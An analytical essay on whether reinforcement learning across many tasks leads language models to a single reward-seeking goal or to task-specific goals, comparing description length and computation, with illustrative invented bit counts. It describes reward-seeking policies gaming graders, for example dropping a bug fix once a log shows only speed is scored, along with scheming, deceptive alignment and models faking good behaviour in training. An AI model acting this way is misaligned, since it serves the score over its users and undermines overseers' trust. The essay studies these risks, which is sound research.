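# One general goal of success or many task-specific goals: which is the cheaper way to score well across many training tasks?

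## The question and where it came from

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting it to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use this method to train a single model on many tasks, from programming to essay writing. A model that scores well on all of them may have learned one general goal, to achieve whatever earns the score, or a separate goal or habit for each kind of task. Its behavior can look the same either way. Which of these training tends to produce depends partly on which is "cheaper", which can mean that it takes fewer bits to write down or less computation each time the model acts.

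### Policies, environments and graders

Training adjusts a policy, which is a rule that takes in a situation and puts out an action. For a language model, the situation is all the text in front of it (instructions, files, the output of its tools), and the action is the next piece of text or the next command. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives a simple version of the usual training sequence. Developers first pretrain one large neural network to predict parts of a large amount of data, then fine-tune it by reinforcement learning on a wide range of computer-based tasks. The order matters because the network has already learned a good deal about tests, examiners, games and machine learning itself by the time reinforcement learning starts.

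An environment is one training task together with a grader, which scores attempts at the task and may be a program, a person or another model. After each attempt, the training algorithm strengthens the computations that led to high scores and weakens those that led to low ones.

Nothing in this procedure hands the policy a goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, drew the distinction with a bottle cap. A designer searched through possible shapes for one that keeps water in, so the cap is good at keeping water in, but the cap itself pursues nothing. They reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that do well by an objective represented inside the system. A trained network may or may not be one. If it is, its internal objective need not match the score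 that shaped it, and they write the relation like this:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, π_θ for the policy those weights produce, O_base for the score that training uses and O_mesa for the goal inside the policy. Training picks the weights by the score of the resulting behaviour. The internal goal has no place of its own in the left-hand expression, so any goal that leads to top-scoring behaviour will do. (The formula assumes that the policy has a goal and pursues it perfectly, which real networks do not.)

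Their other example is evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness, yet people mostly care about food, company and comfort, and some decide not to have children. The 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* made the same point about machines. It argued that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and that an agent shaped by reward need not value reward. The distinction between being shaped by reward and valuing it is hard to dispute. The essay also predicts that deep reinforcement learning will not produce agents that primarily value their reward signal, which is an empirical claim that could turn out false.

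### Three environments and two policies

Suppose a training run contains three environments: a coding task, an essay and a game. A policy could score highly in all of them with a success goal, which is a single goal of achieving whatever earns the score in each environment. It could also do so with task-specific goals, each of which applies in one environment or one kind of environment.

| Environment | Grader | Policy with a success goal | Policy with task-specific goals |
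|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a faulty program | A program that runs hidden tests and counts the passes | Works out that tests probably decide the score, guesses what they check, writes code to pass them | Aims to make the tests pass, as it does in every coding task |
| Write an essay on a set question | A language model that reads the essay and gives a mark | Works out that a model will judge the essay, guesses what that judge marks up, writes accordingly | Aims at clear structure and confident claims, which this judge happens to mark up |
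| Play a video game | A counter that adds up points | Finds the counter, works out that it is the score, raises it | Aims to collect points |

In every task, the policy with the success goal must first work out from the evidence what the grader rewards, a step called score inference. The other policy skips this step because training has already built the answer into its weights. Hubinger and colleagues draw the same distinction between information about the score that enters a policy through the updates that shape its goal and information that enters through its input, as something the policy learns about its surroundings while it runs.

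If both policies are competent, they write equally good code, earn the same marks for essays and score the same number of points. The training algorithm works from actions and scores, which provide no basis for favouring either policy. Hubinger and colleagues give a small example in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the score depends on the lamp. An agent that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight both press the button as often as they can. In principle, the delay shows that the lamp is what counts, since the reward arrives with the light and not with the press, but training selects on behaviour, which is the same for both agents.

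The tie holds only if the task-specific goals fit the graders, including the graders' faults. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases passed plus a score from a second model. Some of the test cases are wrong, so an agent that cares only about passing the correct ones gets less than the maximum reward. The goal "fix the bug" therefore doesn't quite reach the maximum in the coding task above, and neither does "write a good essay" if the judge scores essays oddly. The post calls a full set of goals that does reach the maximum an optimal kludge. An agent with such a set gets as much reward as one that seeks reward directly.

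The two policies behave differently when a grader changes. If the essay judge is replaced by one that marks down confident claims, and the instructions mention the change, the policy that aims at success immediately has a reason to write a more cautious essay. The policy that aims at confident claims keeps making them until further training corrects it, unless another goal, such as following instructions, overrides the habit.

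### Why short policies might search

The claim that a general goal is a simple way to score well across many training tasks goes back to an argument about compression in the 2019 paper. Hubinger and colleagues argued that training methods favour simple policies. Some methods penalise complexity directly, neural networks seem to fit simple functions more readily than complicated ones, and a network of limited size has to fit its policy into the space it has. A policy with a short description length (the number of bits needed to write it down in a stated language) should therefore have an advantage.

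Their example is a maze. One policy could store the route as a list of turns, while another could store a general method for finding a path through any maze and run it on the current one. If the route has a thousand two-way junctions, the list takes a thousand bits. A longer maze would need a longer list, but the search method would stay the same length. If training selects for short programs, it may therefore produce the search method, even when there is only one training maze.

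Diversity adds a separate push in the same direction, which the paper captures in a toy model. An environment has N different instances, each of which needs a completely distinct policy. Training has a budget P of "optimization power", measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still in play. It can spend f(x) of that budget on building a policy able to do x bits of searching for itself. The rest goes on tuning, spread over all N instances. Each instance then receives

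$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

and training picks the x that makes this largest. The asymmetry is that tuning gets divided by N while search does not, since the policy can point all its searching at whichever instance it faces. Take P = 100 and, purely for illustration, f(x) = x². With two instances the best x is 1, so nearly the whole budget goes on tuning. With ten instances it is 5. From twenty instances upwards it is 10, and the entire budget goes on search.

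Hubinger and colleagues call the simplifying assumptions questionable, and one of them matters a great deal for training on many tasks. N is the number of instances that need completely distinct policies, and they admit that this number depends on how finely the environment is divided. Ten thousand programming exercises with hidden tests might count as ten thousand instances, but if the goal "make the tests pass" works in all of them, they are closer to one instance for the purpose of choosing a goal.

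A preference for search also leaves open which objective the search uses, since a policy can search for code that makes the tests pass just as well as for whatever earns the score (the success goal). The paper comes closer to that question in its discussion of extensive training, where it compares a policy with the full scoring rule written into its goal to one whose goal only points to the rule, wherever the policy finds it. The second goal is essentially the success goal, and a policy with it can be shorter because it can read parts of the rule from its surroundings on each run instead of storing them.

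An earlier passage of the same paper gives a counterargument. Many different goals fit the training tasks about equally well, and some of those will usually be simpler than any goal that tracks the score faithfully. Whether pointing to the score makes a goal simpler also depends on how easily the policy can observe the score. Early humans could not observe DNA, so to aim at spreading their genes they would have needed an inborn model of what genes are, whereas a taste for food connects directly to the senses. A policy can easily find a points counter in the corner of the screen, but it has to infer hidden tests from the bug report and from what it knows of programmers.

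### Why a penalty on time favours habits

The 2019 paper also contains the reply to the compression argument, which is that short programs can be slow. A maze-solver must search every time, while a policy that stores the list of turns only has to read it out. Penalising the computation a policy uses each time it acts can therefore favour doing the work in advance, during training, and leaving the policy with ready-made heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on description length to favour policies that search and a penalty on time to disfavour them.

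They applied the same reasoning to goals. A policy that aims at the score itself has to work out, while it runs, how what it observes relates to the score. This takes computation, and mistakes reduce reward. A policy that aims at a good stand-in for the score has that connection built in, so it can use its computation for planning. Their example is a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it should avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to realise that an injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much longer than reacting to pain.

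So a time penalty works against the success goal in two ways. It discourages search in general, and among policies that do search, it favours those with a ready-made target. The stand-in needs a fairly stable link to the score, which it would not have if a judge's tastes changed from week to week. The paper argues that diverse environments favour search, while complex ones favour stand-ins, because the more complicated the route from action to score, the more work a ready-made target saves. A training run with many unlike tasks is both diverse and complex, so these two effects oppose each other.

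Hubinger and colleagues noted that a system faces a weaker limit on how long it can compute if it can store and reuse intermediate results. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it acts can do this, so score inference may be practical for it where it would not be for a network that must answer in one pass. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that even a heavy time penalty would not rule out deception.

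The 2019 argument rested on theory rather than experiments because its authors expected the phenomenon mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. They called their work speculative. *The behavioral selection model* repeats both halves of the argument for present-day language models. Simplicity favors general motivations, which may need fewer parameters to cover all contexts, while speed favors kludges. The paper also notes that developers might use only a handful of kinds of grader, a possibility the 2019 toy model leaves out. One motivation per kind would then be enough to reach the maximum score.

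### The link to scheming

A policy with a success goal is reward-seeking, meaning that it conditions its behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Scheming is narrower. It means behaving well in training in order to keep or gain power for a different goal later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, draws much the same distinction, and put the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its own situation and was produced by standard training on diverse, long, real-world tasks. Hubinger and colleagues listed three conditions for deceptive alignment, which is closely related to scheming. The policy must have a goal that reaches beyond the next update to its weights, have some model of the objective that training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end at some point. A policy that already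 infers what its graders reward largely meets the second condition, but it may meet neither of the others, and a model that cares only about its score on the current task has no hidden long-term plan to protect. Such a model can still cause trouble, because, as Carlsmith points out, a model that wants only reward may also fake good behaviour to get it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which covers reward-seeking and similar motivations, adds that these motivations are unstable and could develop into longer-term misalignment while the model is in use.

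## State the candidates precisely

To count the bits or computation a policy needs, we have to specify its parts. There are four candidates. A policy could have one general goal of success, store a set of task-specific goals, compose a goal for each task when it comes up, or have no goals at all.

### The parts

All but one of the candidates contain a planner, a component that takes a goal and a situation and returns a course of action. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a forum post from August 2022, uses "search" more narrowly, for a process that evaluates options and returns the best one. A commenter objected that this is only one way to solve problems, and a very inefficient one. People working on hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies and compare few finished solutions. "Planner" here has the commenter's broad sense, so a planner can contain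 many shortcuts and stored partial solutions, as long as it accepts many different goals and works towards whichever one it receives.

Write s for the situation, a for the action and P for the planner. The candidates are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{heuristic table:} \quad & a = H(s) \\
\text{goal list:} \quad & a = P(g_{k(s)},\ s) \\
\text{goal generator:} \quad & a = P(G(s),\ s) \\
\text{success goal:} \quad & a = P(g^{*}(R(s)),\ s)
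\end{aligned}
$$

The heuristic table, H, links features of the situation directly to actions, as in "if near a person, tell a joke". It doesn't represent what the joke is for.

The goal list stores one task-specific goal for each kind of environment, along with a recogniser k that picks which goal to give the planner.

The goal generator, G, is a learned procedure that builds a goal, or a weighted mix of goals, from features of the situation. It has no list of goals, and no step in it estimates what the grader rewards.

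The success goal, g\*, is the same in every environment, and score inference, R, supplies what the grader rewards there.

In the coding task, the essay and the game, they work as follows:

| Candidate | Repair a faulty program | Write an essay on a set question | Play a video game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic table | The error message mentions a missing value, which triggers adding a check at that line | A set question triggers a firm opening sentence and headed parts | A nearby coin triggers a move towards it |
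| Goal list | Recognises a coding task, looks up "make the tests pass", plans | Recognises an essay, looks up "clear structure and confident claims", plans | Recognises a game, looks up "collect points", plans |
| Goal generator | Composes "make the date function handle leap years" from the bug report and the test files, plans | Composes "argue firmly for one side, in clear sections" from the question, plans | Composes "collect the coins on this level before time runs out" from the screen, plans |
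| Success goal | Infers that hidden tests decide the score and what they check, plans to pass them | Infers that a model marks the essay and what it likes, plans to please it | Infers that the counter is the score, plans to raise it |

All the candidates can earn the same score in a familiar environment. The heuristic table behaves differently from the others when the usual method is blocked. If the file that needs the change is read-only, a policy with a planner looks for another way to repair the program, while the heuristic table fails unless one of its entries happens to cover read-only files. The goal list and the goal generator behave differently on a task that falls between familiar kinds. If the task is to write a program's manual, a policy with a goal list has to choose between its coding goal and its essay goal, while a goal generator can combine them and aim for clear prose with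 examples that run.

A trained network need not match any of these exactly. Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" goal-directedness, where roughly the goal and the machinery that pursues it are separate parts, as in the formulas, from "messy" goal-directedness, where they are tangled together. Another commenter on the 2022 post expected networks to learn many heuristics plus a search that relies on them. A single policy could also use heuristics in the game and pursue a success goal in the coding task. Defining the pure cases is still useful because they differ in what training has to store and in what the policy has to work out each time it acts.

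### Turner's case about smiles

The goal generator came out of an online argument in August 2022 that began with a view of Alex Turner's. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues from how updates work. If an agent told a joke because a person was nearby, reward for the joke strengthens the link from people to jokes. It strengthens a desire for reward only if that desire helped produce the joke.

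Turner then considered a large pretrained network that acts in the world while a person watches through a webcam and presses a reward button whenever the agent's activities make them smile. Training continues until the agent is generally intelligent. Turner expected the agent to develop a variety of computations, each triggered by certain situations and each steering towards things that had accompanied reward in the past. Two common predictions are that the agent seizes the button and that it paralyses the person's face into a smile. He thought the first improbable and the second highly speculative. He also said that he was quite unsure, and that he suspected most other researchers were more certain.

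This view belongs to shard theory, which describes an agent's values as many separate influences activated by different contexts. In an interview with Quintin Pope, a leading shard theory researcher, Filan (2023) asked whether a superhuman AI would be a "ruthless coherent" optimiser or a mishmash of contextually activated desires.

One objection to Turner's case is that a pretrained language model can learn about the reward button without finding it by chance, because its training data describes reinforcement learning. Even GPT-3, an early large language model, could have generated text saying that pressing the button brings more reward than doing what people want. The reply was that having this fact in its world model doesn't give it a motive to press the button, just as people know that their brains have reward circuits but most don't live to activate them.

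The answer is right that knowing about reward is different from wanting it, but the objection still weakens Turner's case when applied to pretrained models. If a model thinks about the grader while it works on a task, and the thought helps it score, the update strengthens that way of thinking along with everything else that led to the action. Turner's argument shows that a policy needn't want reward just because training uses it, but it doesn't show that no success goal will form.

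### The argument from compactness

John Wentworth replied that Turner had left out compression. He argued that training selects for compact policies as well as for high reward. A policy that needs fewer parameters leaves more free to vary, so more settings of the weights produce it and training is more likely to find it. Hubinger and colleagues had used compactness to explain why a policy might search for plans, and Wentworth applied it to what the policy values. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* quotes his conclusion that one can probably rule out Turner's spread of situational computations, because it is much less compact than "an explicit search process + simple objective(s)".

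Wentworth thought the simple objective could be any compact goal that tracked reward almost perfectly during training, not necessarily reward itself. He also allowed for more than one such goal. He roughly estimated that a few tens of simple things generate all human values, and he guessed that machine learning would produce fewer. So his argument counts against a large heuristic table but not against a short list of goals, and a success goal is only one of the simple objectives it permits.

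Someone else in the discussion agreed with him, but only for training on very many tasks. They argued that an agent trained only on smiles would gain nothing from the generality of search, so Turner's spread was more likely for that agent. Soon afterwards, in the 2022 post on inner search, the same person argued that with fixed computation, gradient descent may not favour short descriptions strongly enough to produce search at all.

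### Goals that a procedure generates

The reply that introduced the goal generator accepted most of Wentworth's premises, including that some kind of search takes place and that compact policies have an advantage. But it denied that the search must therefore have the same goal everywhere.

The reply pointed out that the trick that makes a planner compact also works on goals. A policy can store a procedure that generates goals for the planner from the environment and the policy's current beliefs. Those goals would steer towards behaviour that earned high reward in similar training situations. The result looks much like Turner's spread of situational computations, though it involves more sophisticated thinking. A preference for simplicity doesn't count against it.

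When asked why this would be simpler, the respondent said that a generator is simpler than memorising each goal individually. This compares a goal generator with the goal list, but doesn't show that the generator is shorter than a success goal with score inference, which stores only one goal.

Another participant suspected that the difference was only semantic. Someone who wants to win aims at one thing in chess and another in football, but we still say that the person has a single goal, winning. On this view the generator is the goal, and its outputs are local versions of it.

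The defender of the generator called this a type error, because a procedure that produces goals is not one of those goals. Similarly, a search process is not a plan and a language model is not a collection of sentences, even though each can be seen as many plans or many sentences in compressed form. Someone who watches a person play many games may notice a pattern and call it "winning", but that label describes the behaviour and shouldn't be used to name the machinery that produced it.

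The other side then argued that goals form a chain, from being a winner to winning at chess, to winning this game, to gaining ground this turn, to making this move. The early steps look like setting goals and the late ones like solving problems, but no sharp line divides them. On this view, the reply's "goal generator" would be the ordinary planner working on the early part of the chain, with a more general goal as its input. A policy whose generator had no goal above it would be an odd special case.

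This dispute is partly about words. Both sides accept that the policy aims at different things in different environments and that shared machinery produces those aims. The point about types is correct, but it doesn't distinguish the goal generator from the success goal. In the formulas above, G and R both take in the situation and return something that sets the planner's target, so by type alone, a success goal with score inference is also a goal generator.

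A goal generator responds to features that went along with reward in training, while score inference responds to evidence about the grader, including kinds of evidence that training never contained. Suppose a chess club announces that tonight the first player to be checkmated wins. A player who wants to win tries to get checkmated. A player whose training has only linked the sight of a chessboard to the goal of checkmating the opponent plays as usual. Only the first player can fairly be described as trying to win, although nobody could have told the two apart on any earlier evening.

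The answer may also change during training. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, a later essay, grants that shard theory describes a real stage in the formation of an agent's values. It then argues that a greedy process such as gradient descent keeps updating the agent in a way that favours "wrapper-minds", agents organised around pursuing a fixed goal. If this is right, a policy could have several contextual goals halfway through training and something closer to a single goal at the end.

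### Success as an observer's summary

All four candidates score well everywhere, including a heuristic table with no goals in it, so high scores don't show that a policy contains a goal of success. The exchange about "winning" overlooks this, which is easy to do with trained models. An observer sees a policy score well in many environments, describes it as aiming at success, and then treats that description as a claim about a part inside the policy.

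Chess programs are the usual example, since people say they try to win. *Chess bots do not have goals* disputes this. After training, a chess bot gets no reward for winning and no feedback when it loses. It has no information that the boards it receives come from the same game. If its opponent makes an illegal move, it doesn't protest or cheat in return. It sets no traps for weaker players and doesn't look for more games to win.

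The lack of reward after training is weak evidence, because an agent can pursue a goal that nobody is rewarding at the time. The missing traps and the indifference to illegal moves are better evidence against a broad goal of winning games by whatever means work, but they don't rule out a narrow goal over positions on the board. Some chess programs plainly have such a narrow goal, because they score positions and choose moves that lead to good ones.

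We also can't tell how a program works from how well it plays. The discussion under *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* contrasts two game-playing systems that a spectator would say are trying to win. AlphaZero, in its full form, searches through tens of thousands of positions before it selects a move. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, very likely does no such search.

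### Change the score and keep the cues

If a policy's record of success can't identify its goal, a change in what earns the score might. Divide the situation into the familiar cues, c, and the evidence about what the grader rewards, e. In training the two go together. Bug reports come with hidden tests and set questions come with the same judge, so a policy can score well by responding to either. The test keeps c as it was and replaces e with evidence of a different grader, e′. The candidates then differ:

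$$
G(c, e) = G(c, e'), \qquad R(c, e) \neq R(c, e')
$$

In one version of the coding task, the policy gets the usual bug report, test files and request to fix the bug, but the folder also contains a log from the grader. The log shows that the score now depends only on how fast the program runs and that nobody runs the tests any more. A policy with a heuristic table still adds its check for missing values. One with a goal list still tries to make the tests pass, and one with a goal generator still composes a goal about leap years. A policy with a success goal infers that only speed counts and starts removing slow code, whether or not that fixes the bug.

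A valid test has to meet three conditions. The policy must be able to notice that the grader has changed, since otherwise even a policy that aims at success couldn't respond. The weights must stay fixed, because further training on the new scores would teach a policy with any of the candidate goals to adapt. And the information about the change shouldn't read like an instruction. If the policy reads in the video game's rules that the lowest total wins, it will avoid coins whether it aims to follow the rules or to score well. The coding version avoids this problem because the user still asks for a repaired program, while the log shows that the grader rewards something else.

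Testing with a single kind of notice isn't enough either. If training often included grader logs, and policies that read them scored better, a goal generator could have learned to treat a log as one more feature when composing its goal. It would pass a test based on logs but fail one in which the evidence came from, say, an email between two developers. The more varied and unfamiliar the evidence that a policy follows, the stronger the case for a success goal. A generator that followed every kind of evidence about the grader, however new, would be doing score inference, and any remaining disagreement about what to call it would only be about terminology.

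Results can also be partial. The reply to Wentworth considers a hypothetical generator that produces a mix of goals, so a policy might speed up the program a little and still fix the bug. Measuring what share of attempts follow the new score, and how far, is then more informative than a single yes or no. A policy might follow the new score for its own sake or as a means to something else. The test can't distinguish these cases, and both count as reward-seeking.

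A policy that sticks to the old cues is harder to interpret than it looks. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied how far behaviour reveals what an agent wants when nobody knows how rational the agent is. They modelled a policy π as the output of a planner p applied to a reward function R, so π = p(R), where R is what the agent wants, not score inference. Very different pairs of p and R can produce the same behaviour. For example, a planner that always picks the best action for R behaves exactly like one that always picks the worst action for −R. They showed that observing more behaviour doesn't remove this ambiguity and that a preference for simple explanations doesn't reliably pick out the true pair, so inferring what the agent wants also requires an assumption about how it plans.

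In the coding test, a policy that keeps trying to pass tests nobody runs could have a goal list and a good planner, or a success goal and poor score inference. Giving all the candidates the same planner doesn't settle which, because score inference is an extra part that can fail by itself. To help tell them apart, the tester can ask the policy, in a separate session with the same files, what the grader now rewards, and can also instruct it to make the program as fast as possible. If the policy answers correctly and carries out the instruction well, but still tries to pass the old tests in the main task, the claim that it has a success goal becomes hard to defend. The remaining possibility is that it has a success goal and understood the log but didn't believe it, which the tester can check by making the evidence stronger. Researchers have run versions of this test on language models, which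 might disbelieve the evidence because they sometimes suspect that they are being tested.

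## Count the bits each candidate needs

The description length of a heuristic table or a goal list grows with every environment it covers, while a success goal needs a large but fixed number of bits for score inference. The success goal is therefore the shortest candidate only if there are enough environments. The number needed depends on the description language and on what the network has already learned.

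### Length depends on the language

The usual starting point is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output in a chosen programming language. A thousand alternating a's and b's have low complexity because one line of code prints them, while a thousand random letters have high complexity because any program that prints them has to more or less contain them. The complexity K(π) of a policy π is the length of the shortest program that takes in a situation and returns the action π would take.

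No algorithm can compute K in general. A search for the shortest program would have to run every shorter one, and some of those never stop. Any program that works gives an upper limit on K, so claims that one policy is shorter than another compare only the shortest known descriptions of each.

The choice of language matters too, but only up to a point. For any two general-purpose languages there is a constant c, roughly the length of a translator between them, such that

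$$|K_1(\pi) - K_2(\pi)| \le c \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

Writers on complexity often ignore the constant, but Carlsmith wasn't sure they can here. A language with a built-in command for score inference makes the success goal much shorter but leaves the goal list the same length. The theorem does imply that if the goal list grows with each new environment and the success goal doesn't, the success goal eventually becomes the shorter of the two in every language, though the number of environments this takes depends on the language.

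Carlsmith also separates two meanings of a simple policy. "Re-writing simplicity" is the length of the program that results from rewriting what a network does in a language such as Python. "Parameter simplicity" depends on how many of its own parameters the network uses to do it. A policy can be simple in the first sense but not the second. For example, a loop that repeats a step a thousand times is very short in Python, but a network that has to answer in one pass can't loop, so it may need separate parameters for each repetition. Carlsmith mostly uses parameter simplicity, because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate. This removes the arbitrary choice of programming language, but the measure still depends on the network's architecture, which affects how many parameters each operation needs.

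He left open how to measure parameter simplicity. One answer comes from Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, who count how precisely the weights must be set. If W is the space of all possible weights and V(ε) is the volume of the region where the network behaves as required, to within a tolerance ε, then the behaviour has a code of length

$$\log_2 \frac{\text{Vol}(W)}{V(\varepsilon)}$$

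Each halving of the region of weights that produces a behaviour adds one bit to that behaviour's code. Behaviours that need many weights set exactly therefore have longer codes than those that persist through large changes to the weights. In tests of a related estimate of complexity on Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters, models with higher estimated complexity tended to be harder to compress. When the weights were compressed by rounding, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This method could in principle measure whether a success goal needs fewer bits than a list of goals, but nobody has yet used it to compare them.

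People also sometimes call a policy simple when they only mean that training is likely to produce it. Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity". This sense of simplicity can't support the compactness argument, which needs a measure of length that doesn't depend on which policy training will favour.

### What the network already knows

Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper, simplified the count in his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* by dividing a model into a world model (its knowledge of how things work), an optimisation procedure, and an objective. All the policies he compared needed a good world model and a good optimiser, so they differed in length only because of their objectives. He didn't expect real networks to divide so neatly.

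For a pretrained language model, there is a further reason to leave out the world model. The network learned most of it from predicting text, before reinforcement learning began. Writing W now for the world model, the total length is approximately

$$K(W, \pi) \approx K(W) + K(\pi \mid W)$$

where K(π | W) is the length of the shortest program for π that can call on anything in W. The first term is the same whichever policy training goes on to produce, so the comparison depends on the second. A network trained from scratch by reinforcement learning is different. It would have to learn what a test or an examiner is before it could aim to satisfy one, and that cost would count against the success goal.

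Goals need far fewer bits under the conditional count. Suppose a network already has a concept of honesty, which it uses to predict what people will say. To make honesty a goal, training only has to connect that concept to the part of the network that selects actions, and this connection is called a pointer.

Pointing to a complex concept may take no more bits than pointing to a simple one. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent, but once a network has both concepts, it's hard to see why pursuing one should take many more parameters than pursuing the other. The number of bits could still differ if the network stored its concepts in something like a numbered database, with the simplest first. In his example, pleasure is at location 15 and wabi-sabi at location 125,355. Those addresses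 take 4 and 17 bits in binary, a difference of only 13 bits. Carlsmith doubts that we should rely on this picture, and nobody knows whether networks look up concepts this way.

A pointer can also rely on the environment for some of the information it needs. Hubinger's example is a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother. The rule is very short because it contains no description of a duck, but a duckling that sees a person first will follow the person. Similarly, a success goal points to something like "whatever decides the score here", and each environment determines what that is.

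It is less clear what the pointer should pick out. In the talk, Hubinger noted that a model could interpret "the reward signal" as the output of a mathematical function, the value held in certain transistors, or something else. He thought a model was unlikely to have the literal reward signal as its goal, because the signal is usually complex to specify in terms of the model's surroundings. The pointer has to cover the count of passed tests in the coding task, the mark on the essay and the points total in the game. A model trained on a lot of text about exams and competitions probably has a general concept of scoring well, so the pointer itself may need few bits. Score inference, the procedure that turns this concept into a specific target for the task, may need many.

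The target that score inference produces doesn't add to the description length. Hubinger distinguishes a network's weights, which training determines, from its activations, which are temporary values computed from the current input. If a policy infers during a task that hidden tests decide the score, that conclusion exists only in the activations. The policy needs more computation to reach it, but its weights don't need to store a separate target for that task.

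### A worked example

The following numbers are made up to show how the comparison works. Nobody has measured any of them in a real network. Let N be the number of environments, each of which needs its own goal.

- Each environment adds 500 bits of heuristics, about as much as 60 characters of plain text.
- A planner takes 50,000 bits, and every candidate except the heuristic table needs one.
- A pointer to a goal takes 50 bits.
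- A goal generator takes 20,000 bits, plus 5 bits per environment to correct its mistakes.
- Score inference takes 100,000 bits and needs no corrections.

| Candidate | Length in bits | N = 10 | N = 200 | N = 1,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic table | 500N | **5,000** | 100,000 | 500,000 | 50,000,000 |
| Goal list | 50,000 + 50N | 50,500 | **60,000** | 100,000 | 5,050,000 |
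| Goal generator | 50,000 + 20,000 + 5N | 70,050 | 71,000 | **75,000** | 570,000 |
| Success goal | 50,000 + 100,050 | 150,050 | 150,050 | 150,050 | **150,050** |

The heuristic table is shortest for up to 111 environments, the goal list from 112 to 444, and the goal generator from 445 to 16,009. At 16,010 the generator and the success goal tie, and above that the success goal is shortest.

On these numbers, the compactness argument holds for very diverse training but not for training with a few hundred environments. If the goal list were the only alternative, the success goal would be shorter from 2,002 environments. Including the generator raises that threshold to eight times as many, because the generator, like the success goal, shares most of its machinery across environments.

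The threshold between the generator and the success goal has a simple formula. If score inference takes S bits, the generator takes G bits and each correction takes c bits, they tie at

$$N^* = \frac{S + 50 - G}{c}$$

If score inference takes 200,000 bits instead of 100,000, the two candidates tie at 36,010 tasks instead of 16,010. If it stays at 100,000 bits but the corrections take 1 bit per task instead of 5, they tie at 80,050 tasks. If the generator needs no corrections, the success goal takes more bits however many tasks there are.

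The count includes corrections because a short policy that makes mistakes doesn't fully describe high-scoring behaviour. Minimum description length, a method for choosing between models, applies the same idea. It minimises |H| + |D:H|, where |H| is the length of the model and |D:H| is the length of the data when encoded using the model (*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, 2025). A short model that predicts poorly has a small |H| but a large |D:H|. Similarly, a generator that proposes the wrong goal for some environments must either store corrections or lose reward.

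The example favors the success goal by assuming that score inference never needs correcting. In the essay task, the judge gives higher scores to confident claims. If nothing in the task reveals this, a policy can infer that a language model will mark the essay but not that this particular model rewards confidence. It has to store that fact, just as a generator would. If score inference needed 3 bits of correction per environment and the generator needed 5, the gap would shrink to 2 bits, and the tie would move to 40,025 environments. If both needed 5 bits, the generator would stay shorter however many environments there were. With very many environments, the fixed part of each policy's length hardly matters, and the shorter policy is the one that can infer more about each grader from its evidence and so has to store less.

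N may also be far smaller than the number of tasks. A run with a million tasks but ten kinds of grader could need only ten goals. The goal list would then take 50,500 bits, about a third the length of the success goal.

#### The cost of recognising the context

Every candidate also needs a way to recognise its context. A heuristic needs a trigger, which the 500 bits per environment can include. A goal list needs a recogniser to select the goal that applies, which the sum above left out. If the network already has a concept of each kind of task, each entry needs a second 50-bit pointer, to link "coding task" to "make the tests pass", for example. The list then takes 50,000 + 100N bits and is the shortest candidate only for 126 to 210 environments. If some environments look alike but need different goals, telling them apart takes more bits.

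The goal generator and the success goal need no separate entry for each context, but they do need bits for recognition. A generator has to identify which features of a bug report matter. Score inference has to recognise evidence about graders in very different forms and detect when nothing is being scored. The example includes all of this in their fixed bit totals, and these recognition requirements are one reason to doubt that score inference is small. Carlsmith similarly points out that scheming models' extra reasoning could need extra parameters as well as extra time.

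### When pretraining supplies the parts

The largest bit counts in the example are for procedures that a pretrained language model may already have. Such a model can make plans. Given a bug report, it can also suggest a sensible aim, as a goal generator does, or infer what hidden tests would probably check, which is score inference. If a part already exists, the policy needs only enough bits to refer to it. The table below counts 50 bits for each part that pretraining supplies and keeps all the other numbers the same.

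| Already in the network | Shortest candidate as N grows |
|---|---|
| None of the parts | Heuristics to 111, goal list to 444, generator to 16,009, then success goal |
| Score inference | Heuristics to 100, then success goal |
| Goal generator | Heuristics to 101, generator to 19,999, then success goal |
| Score inference and goal generator | Heuristics to 100, then success goal |
| Planner, score inference and goal generator | Goal list for 1, generator from 2 to 9, then success goal |

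(The generator and the success goal tie at 16,010 environments in the top row, at 20,000 in the third and at 10 in the last.)

If pretraining supplies only score inference, the threshold for the success goal falls from about 16,000 environments to about 100. This is the best case for the compactness argument, but there is little reason to expect it. Human-written text contains many examples of someone reading a request and forming a suitable aim, so a model that has learned from it to guess what examiners want has probably also learned to form suitable aims.

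When both procedures are available, which candidate is shorter depends on small numbers of bits. In the last row, the success goal takes 150 bits and the generator takes 100 bits plus its corrections. A generator that never needs correcting is 50 bits shorter than the success goal at every N. If it needs a 5-bit correction in each of a thousand environments, it is 4,950 bits longer. Pretraining weakens the claim that a success goal is too complex to learn, but it also makes the generator, its main rival, about as short before corrections.

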